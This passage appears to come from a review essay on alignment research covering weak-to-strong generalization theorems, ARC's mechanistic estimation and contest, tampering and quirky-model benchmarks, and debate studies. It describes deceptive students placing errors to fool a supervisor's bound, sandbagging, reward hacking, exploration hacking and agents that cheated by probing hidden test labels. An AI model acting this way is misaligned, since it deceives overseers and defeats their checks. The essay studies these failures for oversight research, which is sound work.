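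A student that represents meaning has a harder time copying the rule. Suppose one review calls a film an incredible waste of two hours, and the rule labels it positive. Many reviews with a similar meaning contain "horrible", and the rule labels those correctly. If the student gives similar reviews the same label, it can copy the mistake only by getting many of the others wrong, so it matches the teacher's labels better overall by correcting the mistake.

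The theorem measures this with a number c, which is larger when the teacher's correct and incorrect cases have more neighbours in each other's group. In the simplest form, for a student that always treats neighbours alike, and with α as the teacher's error rate:

student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α × (1 − 1.5c)

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. For one class of review, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time, the student disagreed with it on 12% of cases, and c was about 0.85. The formula bounds the student's error at 9%, and a tighter version bounds it at 5%. The student's error was 4% in the worst of five runs. For the other class, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the tighter bound was 37%, so the theory did not guarantee any improvement. The student got 35% wrong, slightly more than its teacher. The theory also bounded the student's error on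 reviews that had no label, where the student did much better than guessing.

This is a better test than most theorems in the field get, because the bound separated the case where the student improved from the case where it didn't. But the test covers only one small dataset. Lang and colleagues also estimated c by a rough search, since finding its exact value is infeasible. The search required correct labels, so a supervisor of a superhuman model couldn't run the same check on the questions that matter most.

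### How much a student can gain, and who can tell

The theorems of 2025 and 2026 deal more with limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and on the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. It traces the main limits to a poor teacher and to fitting the student too closely to the teacher's labels.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied how much a student can improve on its teacher in simple two-layer networks where only the last layer learns and the student is far wider than the teacher. Medvedev and colleagues had proved in 2025 that the student's error can't be lower than the square of the teacher's, on a scale where a model that has learned nothing has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.30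 can therefore produce a student with an error of 0.09 at best. Oliveira and Paquette showed that for some targets a student can approach this limit, up to a constant factor, if training stops at the right time. Their result for the standard type of network rests on an unproved assumption that simulations support. If training never stops, the student reproduces the teacher. With more complicated targets, different parts of the task need different stopping times, and the improvement can be smaller.

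*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, for students that learn in a linear way, a developer cannot tell whether weak-to-strong training worked without some correct labels or a good deal of knowledge about how the teachers learned. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' answers and the students' answers are all identical and only the unseen truth differs. In both, one of the students disagrees with its teacher by 1. In the first situation, the teacher's error is 3.25 and that student's is 4.25, so training increased the error. In the second, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training reduced it. Without correct labels, no procedure can do better than a coin toss at telling these situations apart in the worst case.

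Charikar and colleagues' theorem would predict an improvement of 1 in both situations, but it doesn't apply because the truth lies partly outside what the student can learn. Nothing the developer can observe would reveal this. Li and Cai are fairly optimistic about the remedy, because a modest number of correct labels can determine which teachers to trust. That number depends more on how many teachers there are than on the size of the student.

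They also prove that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, which depends on how much of the teacher's error the student can absorb. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

### A student that chooses where to err

All these bounds limit average error, so they have the same weakness as a 99% success rate. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and a completely wrong answer counts as an error of 1. Even Oliveira and Paquette's best case, an error of 0.09, would then allow 90,000 wrong answers in a million, and the student could choose which ones.

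A deceptive student also breaks the assumption that training finds the closest fit to the teacher, which might lead the supervisor to underestimate the student's error. Suppose an honest student would have an error of 0.18 and a disagreement of 0.12. A dishonest one behaves identically, except that it gives completely wrong answers on 2% of all questions, chosen from those that the teacher and the honest student both get right. Its true error rises to 0.20 and its disagreement to 0.14. A supervisor who trusts the formula would subtract 0.14 from the teacher's error of 0.30 and conclude that the student's error is at most 0.16, which is lower than the honest student's error even though the true error is higher.

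This is a problem for the whole approach, since a weak supervisor wants the student to disagree when the supervisor is wrong but can't easily check which disagreements are justified. Lang and colleagues' condition doesn't remove the problem, because it allows the student to treat similar cases differently on a small share of inputs, and a dishonest student could put its errors there. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raises the related concern that a strong student may behave well where its teacher knows the subject and badly where the teacher doesn't.

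Experiments have gone further than the theorems here. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) describes models that researchers had trained to perform below their ability. Weak supervision reliably restored their full performance when the researchers combined training on examples with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led to reward hacking, and examples alone weren't enough when the supervisor was much weaker. The summary published by MATS, a research training programme, makes clear that this success depended on the models being unable to tell training from real use. A model that can tell the difference can perform well in training and go back to underperforming afterwards, a possibility that none of the theorems discussed here includes.

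### What reached the laboratories

The theory has had little visible effect on how laboratories train models. The clearest recent test is Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic project in which nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

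The result is less impressive outside that dataset. The teacher and student were small Qwen models with half a billion and four billion parameters. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew too little information from the larger model. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out some hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

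Wen and colleagues don't credit any theorem for the agents' methods. The method closest to the theory is Overlap Density, which favours examples whose weak labels agree with those of their neighbours in the strong model's representation. This resembles Lang and colleagues' reasoning about neighbours, and Shin and colleagues used the term "overlap density" in a 2025 theoretical analysis. The agents may well have known this work, but Wen and colleagues present the idea as one that people might not have thought of. The method recovered 75% of the gap, less than the agents' best methods did.

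Radhakrishnan's practical advice seems to have fared better than the theorems. One of the baselines in Wen and colleagues' study trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher, so the study compares the two approaches directly, as Radhakrishnan had recommended. Two of the study's five authors, Kirchner and Leike, also worked on the 2023 experiment, which may explain some of the continuity.

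Other researchers have moved from labels to longer reasoning. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learned mathematics from a smaller expert model and improved from 38.9% to 56.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the expert scored 51.8%. Ordinary training, in which the student imitated the expert more directly, reached 54.4% but slightly lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) objects that if training rewards a student for matching its teacher, the student that earns the most reward is a copy of the teacher or of something derived from it. It instead uses the change that training produced in the weak model to adjust the strong model's own learning.

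That objection is the theorists' point about perfect copying, but Burns and colleagues' paper had already made the danger plain. *Trust Functions* (2026) is a more direct case, because it cites Charikar and colleagues as part of the reason for learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. The theorem only partly supports that reasoning. In the house-price example, removing the street-number mistakes would cut the teacher's error to 0.18 and the disagreement to zero, but the student's error would stay at 0.18. Filtering labels helps only if it removes mistakes that the student would have copied, as Li and Cai's analysis implies.

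Older theory may have been more useful. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* adapts peer prediction, a method economists designed to reward honest reporting when nobody can check the answers. The adapted method scores a model's answers by how well they help predict other models' answers, without using correct labels.

No theorem seems to have predicted a result that experimenters later found. The best candidate is the idea that a teacher's value depends on how its errors fit the student. Li and Cai cite 2025 experiments by Goel and colleagues in which the gains depended on how well teacher and student complemented each other, as well as on accuracy. But Burns and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that equally accurate teachers could produce very different students. Theorists have also left largely unexplained one of the main questions from the experiments: why students recovered so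 much more of the gap on language questions than on reward modelling.

The influence of experiment on theory is easy to see. Burns and colleagues ended with questions for future research, including whether anyone could estimate a student's error without labels and how different teacher errors affect the student. Li and Cai answer versions of both questions with their theorems.

### The standard the theorists chose

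Academic theorists adopted the experimenters' measure of success as well as their problem. They prove that a student's average error is low when it sincerely tries to fit its labels, which is the kind of performance that counts under empirical adequacy. Lang and colleagues also weakened an older requirement that a student's answers stay the same under every small change to the input. They now require this only for most small changes, partly because experiments had shown that students improve without special training to resist them.

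Charikar and colleagues allow the teacher to be wrong in any way, so the results do have a worst-case element. This is a strength, because human errors won't be random. But ARC's standard is about the model under supervision, and these theorems assume that this model is honest.

The choice was reasonable for explaining OpenAI's results, which were also averages over models that showed no sign of deception. But it limits what the episode can show about convergence. The experiment brought university learning theorists into AI oversight, and they used the experiment's standard from the start. ARC and others who already held the worst-case standard did not have to give it up.

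## Theory groups' own experiments and benchmarks

University theorists could build on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment because they were trying to explain its results. ARC had no such experiment to start from, because laboratories measure how a model behaves on the inputs they try, while ARC wants to predict behavior on untried inputs. So it has built its own tests, on networks so small or artificial that they have little in common with a chatbot.

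### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple plan for training a safe model. A developer builds a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps by having a group of existing language models investigate anything suspicious. One process then searches for the kinds of input that most often set off the detector, while another trains the model to set it off less often. Both require an estimate of how often the model fails on a given kind of input. Getting this estimate by drawing inputs at random and counting the failures takes far too many samples when failures are rare.

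Knowing how the network works could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. All three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so a developer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it happen. Estimating each condition separately takes about a million samples, or 3 million in total. At a million samples a second, that is three seconds instead of about 32,000 years. These estimates would be rough, because a million samples contain only one hit on average. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take about 100 million samples, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

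The saving depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the detector goes off once in a million inputs, and the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ is too low by a factor of a trillion. This is a danger with deceptive models, because several warning signs can share a cause when a model misbehaves only if it expects to get away with it. ARC's method would have to find that cause in the weights. ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, possibly as long as the network itself, and doesn't expect people to understand it.

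The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this can be done for any kind of network. Given a suitable explanation of the network, some mechanistic estimator should predict its average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in about the same computing time. If sampling would have time to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator must satisfy

average of (estimate − true mean)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

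Both averages are over many related questions about the same network. ARC added them because, with only one question, the explanation could contain the answer. With time for 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25, so the estimator's typical error can be at most half a percentage point.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The working rule, according to Michael Winer of ARC, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, and outputs 1 on all 100 that someone tries. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator that expected an average of 0, and had no other evidence, would count only the 100 inputs it had seen and estimate about 0.0001. That is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1, but ARC thinks that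 a short explanation would then exist, and the estimator could use it. The rule is this strict because any method that extrapolates from tests would give the wrong answer for a model that behaves well only when tested.

The principle wouldn't solve the one-in-10¹⁸ problem by itself, since an estimator that only matched sampling would also miss the failure. ARC hopes that an estimator that does at least as well as sampling on every network will do far better on trained ones, because training gives them a lot of structure it can exploit.

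A second version of the principle holds that an algorithm running alongside training can also find the explanation, building it up with about as much compute as training uses. Winer draws on cryptography to argue for running the algorithm during training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If a model's weights could be scrambled in the same way, studying them after training would be hopeless. A company using ARC's method would therefore have to run it throughout training and might pay twice as much, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

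### From language models to random networks

ARC's earlier experiments used real but very small language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often transformers with up to four layers would produce a particular word when it was too rare for ordinary sampling to find. One approach, importance sampling, favours inputs that make the word more likely, then corrects the estimate for this bias. Another fits a simple distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This result was awkward for ARC because importance sampling has to find inputs that come close to triggering the behaviour, and a capable model might make those very hard to find.

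ARC has since worked on simpler networks. In January 2026 it released a set of small trained models as test cases for efforts to understand networks completely. The models perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Jacob Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest model ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding another with 432 parameters but failed.

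Results have been better for random networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian noise as input. Instead of running the network, the method starts from the known statistics of the noise and calculates how each layer changes them. The simplest version tracks only the average activity of each unit. A better version also tracks how pairs of units vary together, and a still better one adds third cumulants, which measure, among other things, how lopsided each unit's activity is. For wide networks, the method gives more accurate estimates than sampling, both in theory and in practice, but it breaks down when the networks are deep.

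### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In mid-2026, ARC and AIcrowd turned this problem into a public contest. An entrant's program receives the weights of a random perceptron and has to estimate its average output within a fixed computing budget. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum value set for that share. Entrants may use any method, including sampling.

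The first networks were 256 units wide and had 8 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth to 32 layers, set a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per network, and offered $50,000 in prizes. At two operations per weight, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. Phase 2 used wider, shallower networks with a budget for about the same number of runs, and offered another $100,000 in prizes.

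| Round | Network | Weights | Strongest methods known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 wide, 8 layers | 0.5 million | Variants of ARC's cumulant method, combined with learned corrections |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 layers | 2.1 million | Variations of sampling |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 16.8 million | Cumulant methods near the top; the leaders' methods were undisclosed in September |

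In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely. However, AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best Phase 1 entries "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

These entries used cleverer methods than ordinary sampling, though. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), one entrant's survey of the published methods, explains the main trick. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so only the input's direction needs exploring. Several teams replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly. One team calculated that the same number of random inputs would have had about 1.5 times the expected squared error. The method still breaks Winer's rule, because it assumes that the network behaves between the chosen directions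 much as it does on them.

In the deeper networks, mechanistic analysis improved sampling but was not competitive on its own. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the gain from ARC's third-cumulant method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. Team Puffi got a better result in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* by combining the approaches. They calculated the statistics of the early layers and used them to correct an average over chosen inputs, which cut the error by 17.6%, according to the census. Their purely mechanistic entry had 77% less error than the third-cumulant method on a set of test networks, but still about eight times as much as sampling with the evenly spread inputs.

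Two entries had led the public leaderboard with scores far better than any published method could explain, and both disappeared from it when the organisers rescored the entries. ARC had warned that entrants could hack the program that counted their operations, but nobody has said publicly whether that happened here.

The organisers then changed the shape of the networks, with the stated aim of making cumulant methods more competitive. The change seems to have worked. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that a cumulant method scored about 200 times better than pure sampling on the new networks. 504aldo, a one-person team that had Claude write all the code, was then about tenth out of 139. Final results for either phase don't seem to be public, although an entrant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November.

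ARC's prediction failed in Phase 1, at least among published methods, and may have succeeded in Phase 2. Width explains most of the difference. Phase 1 had one layer for every 8 units of width and Phase 2 had one for every 64, and ARC had already said that its methods work for wide networks and break down in deep ones. Real language models are also wide for their depth (GPT-3 had 96 layers and a width of 12,288), so Phase 2's shape may be more relevant. But Phase 2 isn't an independent test of the prediction, because the organisers chose its shape to help the methods that had lost in Phase 1.

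The prediction is also hard to refute, though a contest could confirm it. It concerns the best possible algorithm, and a contest shows only the best one found so far. ARC can always answer that the right method for 32 layers exists but nobody has found it, and that could be true.

A more basic limit is that the organisers calculated the "correct" answers by sampling each network about a billion times. An estimator could therefore score very well while missing every event rarer than one in a billion, and ARC wants an alternative to sampling because of those events. The score is also an average over many random networks, so it is closer to empirical adequacy than to ARC's worst-case standard.

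Besides rewarding scores, ARC set aside $30,000 of the prize money for the ideas that most improve its understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and code that nobody can follow. 504aldo's entry shows why ARC might want to consider more than the score. One step roughly halved the entry's error using a pattern 504aldo had found through measurement: part of the fourth cumulant was nearly proportional to the covariance, with a different constant for each layer. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight networks and doesn't know why the pattern holds. This is a good example of an experiment giving theorists something to explain, though it concerns random networks and is far removed from oversight.

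### Is small scale a fair objection?

A trillion-parameter model has about 480,000 times as many weights as a Phase 1 network and about 60,000 times as many as a Phase 2 network. Size is probably a smaller problem than the lack of training and realistic inputs. The contest networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing and have no goals to hide. Their inputs are noise, whereas a company cares about the questions people actually ask. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about realistic inputs.

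ARC replies that every trained network starts out random, so it wants to estimate the behaviour of random networks first and then adapt the estimate at each step of training. Hilton compares this to a proof by induction, in which the random network is (part of) the "base case", and expects the inductive step to be much harder. The plan is reasonable, but success with random networks would not show that the method works on trained ones. ARC's failure with the 432-parameter model suggests how difficult trained networks could be, since that model is tiny compared with the contest networks and otherwise differs from them mainly in having been trained.

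Small experiments can also test with little effort whether ARC's programme is wrong, and Christiano thinks a failure could show within 6–12 months. ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to describe a network's structure to an estimator, and Winer says that continued failure to produce one "will be a huge red flag". An experiment on a language model would probably be a worse test, because if the method failed, nobody could tell whether the theory was wrong or the model was just too complicated.

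ARC has had to give up its conjecture that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. It measured this by "cumulative squared error", which is roughly the squared error added up over larger and larger computing budgets. Sampling's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n after n samples, so its total grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. ARC wanted an estimator whose total stays finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases where this is possible, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but also a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires an estimator to do as well as sampling.

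An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof in a direct collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. A laboratory's result therefore changed a theory group's beliefs, which is one requirement for substantive convergence. But OpenAI contributed mathematical ability, which a talented mathematician could also have provided, and no evidence about how models behave under oversight.

Some theory-led experiments use large models. Timaeus, for example, reports work on models with billions of parameters. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its errors during training. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), Kreer and colleagues estimate how much each training example affected a model's behaviour by sampling many slightly altered versions of the model's weights. Mathematical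 ideas can therefore be applied to realistic models, and the criticism that experiments are toy-scale doesn't apply to theorists in general. This work doesn't help ARC much, though, because the method relies on sampling to reach that scale. It explains behaviour that somebody has already chosen to examine and doesn't estimate how often the model would fail on untried inputs.

The more serious objection is that ARC has put mechanistic anomaly detection "mostly on the back burner" while it works on estimation. Mechanistic anomaly detection means noticing when something looks fine for the wrong reason, as the footage does in the vault example. According to Winer, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking if it worked, but nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

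Estimation can't replace a good catastrophe detector. If the detector is easy to fool, even a perfect estimate of how often it goes off could be close to zero while the model causes repeated catastrophes. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, but mostly leaves that problem to other work. Laboratories that train critics to help a weak judge are trying to build something close to a better detector. ARC may therefore need the experimenters' results at least as much as they need ARC's, although neither side seems to have planned for this.

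### Benchmarks that both sides could use

Tasks that would suit both theorists and experimenters have existed since 2023. Two sets come directly from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Fabien Roger and colleagues built one of these benchmarks at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does experimental safety work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) contains four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something good happened. In some cases it did, and in others it didn't, but tampering made all the measurements look good. The method being tested has to tell these cases apart without labels for them. One dataset is a simplified version of the diamond-in-the-vault example.

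Alex Mallen and colleagues made the other set for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. Their best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. They also tried a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which, given one truthful and one untruthful case, rated the untruthful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time.

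Experimenters have a crude but working version of the idea that ARC can't yet define. ARC could fairly object that a model with an obvious switch in its prompt is much easier to catch than one that hides its reasons, and that the 95% figure is an average. But these models would still give ARC something concrete to explain, such as why the detector works on them and how a model could defeat it. None of ARC's three experimental projects of 2026 (the small trained models, the wide random networks and the contest) uses either set of tasks.

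Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed scoring oversight methods such as debate by how much more reward an AI earns for telling the truth than for deceiving. If an AI's average reward is 0.7 for arguing for true answers and 0.4 for false ones, the method scores 0.3. This score is closer to the theorems than the judge's accuracy is, because the theorems are about whether honesty earns more reward than lying. A judge can be right most of the time and still reward certain lies. The score is still an average, though, so it could miss a few important questions on which lying earns more.

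The 2025 benchmark hasn't become a standard test. The five laboratory studies of critics and debate from 2026 used different tasks and scored them differently, and none seems to have used the benchmark as its main test. The debate theorists haven't used it to measure stability, which would need a different experiment. UK AISI includes benchmark design in the research it wants others to do. It is better placed than most to get theorists and experimenters to use the same tasks, but its programme can't make anyone adopt the benchmarks it pays for.

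Benchmarks matter more now that AI agents can do research on any problem with a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents tried to raise scores on public safety benchmarks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

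Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them. By contrast, they describe scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as hard to supervise, and cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research on such problems can be dangerous because people may not notice when it goes wrong. This is a sensible reason to start elsewhere, but it means that automated research will go first to problems outside the theorists' main concerns.

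ARC saw the same opportunity. It held the contest partly because it could now turn some of its core problems into well-defined scores, just as language models were becoming good at improving scores. In this respect ARC now works more like a laboratory than it did in 2021, when it ruled out algorithms on paper. The laboratories don't seem to have influenced that change much, since better models would have given ARC the same reason to make it. The contest's score measures the part of ARC's problem that is easiest to check. The harder part is finding out whether a good answer came about for the right reasons. The quirky models and the tampering datasets still provide the best available scores for that, and ARC isn't competing on those.

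## Agendas, joint authorship and funding

Theorists and experimenters rarely test their methods on the same tasks, but since 2025 two organisations have announced plans to combine theoretical and experimental work. Plans are easy to announce, so it is worth checking them against who writes papers together and who funds the research.

### Plans to join proofs and experiments

UK AISI published the most detailed plan in 2025. Its alignment team sketches a safety case for a method, identifies the missing evidence, and looks for people who could supply it, including complexity theorists and cognitive scientists who have never worked on AI safety. For debate, a developer would have to defend four claims: (1) training has taught the debaters to play the game well, (2) playing well means giving correct answers, (3) the system will behave in use much as it did in training, and (4) a system that is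 correct most of the time is safe enough for its purpose. Theorems are mainly relevant to the second claim, while the first and third also need evidence from real models.

The team turned the gaps into seven experimental problems and seven theoretical ones. Some topics, such as stability, are on both lists. Experimenters would measure stability with both people and AI systems. Theorists would look for ways to turn an unstable argument into a stable one and ask whether debate could work with less stability. Most real arguments have at least one weak point, such as an opening step in which a debater interprets the question, and a mistake there ruins everything after it. The team suspects that deliberate mistakes at such points do more harm than accidental ones, so debate might only have to rule out the deliberate ones.

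Another shared topic is "unexploitable search". If a thousand programs would satisfy a request, a model with aims of its own could pick the one easiest to attack later. Theorists would look for a method that makes the model choose among acceptable answers in a suitably random way, and experimenters would test candidate methods on tasks with a hidden second objective.

No other organisation has published such a clear plan for substantive convergence, but the experimental work it calls for has been slow to appear. About a year and a half later, none of the five laboratory studies of critics and debate from 2026 had measured stability. The first experimental problem on the list was to test debate protocols, including prover-estimator debate, with people or current AI systems. Guan and Hou, two Harvard researchers, trained models on prover-estimator debate, but the models barely learned to play.

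Writing the safety case changed at least one team member's priorities. Replying to a comment on the agenda, they said it had made exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying out behaviour that training would then reinforce, look like a larger part of the problem. This change came from working through an argument rather than from an experiment.

Resolution launched in 2026 with a similar plan and some of the same people. Its founding team has three members from UK AISI, including Irving and Pfau, and four from Timaeus, and it wants 40–80 staff within two years. As one example of how its research areas should help each other, learning theorists and game theorists would work out which equilibria debate training can reach, a question Lechner and colleagues accused debate theorists of neglecting. Resolution wants everyone in one organisation because separate groups might swap ideas only every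 six months, which would allow about six exchanges if superintelligence were three years away.

Resolution would still put theory first, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research is promising. But it accepts that its proofs will concern simplified models, so experiments could still add something to even a formal proof.

### Christiano's case for a backup

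Christiano's reasons for returning to ARC have less to do with combining theoretical and experimental work. In *Returning to ARC*, he sorts most current alignment research into shaping how models generalize, preventing harmful behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. This estimate reflects a worry that the methods could all fail together.

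Things could still go badly in the other 70–80%. Christiano told a reader that existing methods may well be able to work in principle, but that companies may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He considers this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, since a researcher could instead help apply existing methods better.

His estimate of about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals depends on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, which he puts at less than 50-50. He expects ARC's work in the next few years to cut the risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, but they show that his claim is modest, since a backup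 plan with a one-in-ten chance is compatible with most other people running experiments. In a footnote, he says that building scientific understanding should be the large majority of alignment work, and that he underrated it in 2016.

One reader thought ARC's plan belonged with other research on how models generalize and would not have been surprised to see the agendas converge. Christiano partly agreed, but said that most researchers adjust the training process and hope the model behaves well in situations it wasn't trained on, while ARC wants to calculate how the model would behave in those situations and train it on the result. If capable models learn to game their training no matter what developers adjust, the usual approach fails, but ARC's should still work. The two sides therefore agree on the problem, but Christiano has a specific reason to use a different method.

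### What the companies publish

Resolution criticized the companies' safety research for pursuing too few approaches, most of them empirical. It was hiring and raising money at the time, so the companies' own documents are better evidence of what their research covers.

The criticism fits Google DeepMind least well. Google DeepMind (2025) says its route to training AI systems with the right goals is amplified oversight, its name for ways of telling whether an AI's answers are good or bad. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say the 2025 approach paper is still the best statement of their safety team's vision, but the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". This probably leaves less time for long-range theory. Even so, DeepMind employs Brown-Cohen, who has helped prove most of the main debate theorems.

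OpenAI fits the criticism better. At the end of 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed the company's public alignment agenda as "None". The clearest descriptions of its research since then come from recruitment pages. OpenAI says its alignment science team works on scalable methods for honesty, robustness and following instructions, with a focus on reinforcement learning. It also says the team puts promising techniques into the models OpenAI releases. For its oversight team, OpenAI wants people who have trained or debugged large models and can turn vague ideas into reliable experiments. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page for people who want to do research under OpenAI staff, lists areas from scalable oversight to security, all "from the empirical track".

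Pachocki writes that, after seeing steady gains from larger models, OpenAI organised its research around "a small number of very scalable directions" because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He is describing the company's research as a whole, but a safety team inside such a company would probably feel the same pressure.

Anthropic is harder to place. Arb Research links to four documents instead of a single agenda and calls one of them "an old vague view". It also lists 13 safety teams, working on subjects from interpretability and control to model welfare. With that many teams, Anthropic doesn't seem to be making too few bets, although none of the teams has theory in its name. Resolution could reply that the teams all make much the same bet, that developers can find and repair failures in real models as they appear. Christiano's worry about methods failing together supports that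 reply.

These documents can't show whether theory has influenced the companies. They don't give separate figures for the staff or computing power devoted to theory and experiment, and a company that had dropped a project because of a theorist's argument would have no reason to mention it in a job advertisement.

### Who signs the debate papers

Joint authorship is easier to check. The table covers 16 papers and research reports from late 2023 to October 2026. Five prove results about debate between two AIs, and eleven are experiments on debate or critiques. The experiments start with work by Michael and colleagues and a progress update from Anthropic (2023) about an early attempt to train debaters. The set is hand-picked from prominent work and leaves out several experiments from 2025. A "theorem author" is anyone who co-wrote at least one of the five theorem papers.

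| Year | Theorems | Experiments without a theorem author | Experiments with a theorem author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on doubly-efficient debate | Michael and colleagues; Anthropic | None |
| 2024 | None | Khan and colleagues; *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Kenton and colleagues, with Brown-Cohen |
| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on prover-estimator debate | None in the set | None in the set |
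| 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues on how much the judge reads; Li and colleagues; Holland and colleagues | Wells and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues; Guan and Hou; *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Kenton and colleagues, with Brown-Cohen; Arcadia Alignment, with Marshall |

Three of the eleven experimental studies share an author with at least one of the five theorem papers. Brown-Cohen is an author on two of them, both from DeepMind, and on four of the theorem papers. The third, from Arcadia Alignment, lists an S. Marshall, who is almost certainly the Simon Marshall of UK AISI who helped to prove the February 2026 theorem.

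A longer list of experiments would probably make the overlap look smaller, because more of them would come from groups with no theorists. The 2026 study looks less like a turning point because a debate theorist had already worked on DeepMind's 2024 study.

Kenton and colleagues listed Brown-Cohen first on their blog post about the 2026 study, so Brown-Cohen was probably more than an adviser. It is less clear that the theory shaped the experiment. The training study, published in August, used no sub-claims and did not measure stability. In October, Brown-Cohen and three university theorists published a theorem that depends on both sub-claims and stability. The most likely sign of the theory's influence is the check on whether Alice and Bob had stopped improving, which resembles the theorists' question about equilibrium. But an experimenter could easily have thought of that check too, and an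 author list doesn't show who contributed which ideas.

None of Brown-Cohen's six papers has both a debate theorem and an experiment on language models. The nearest recent case, which is not in the table, is 2023 work cited by Li and colleagues on how debaters could learn to reach an equilibrium. It included a small debate experiment alongside its proofs.

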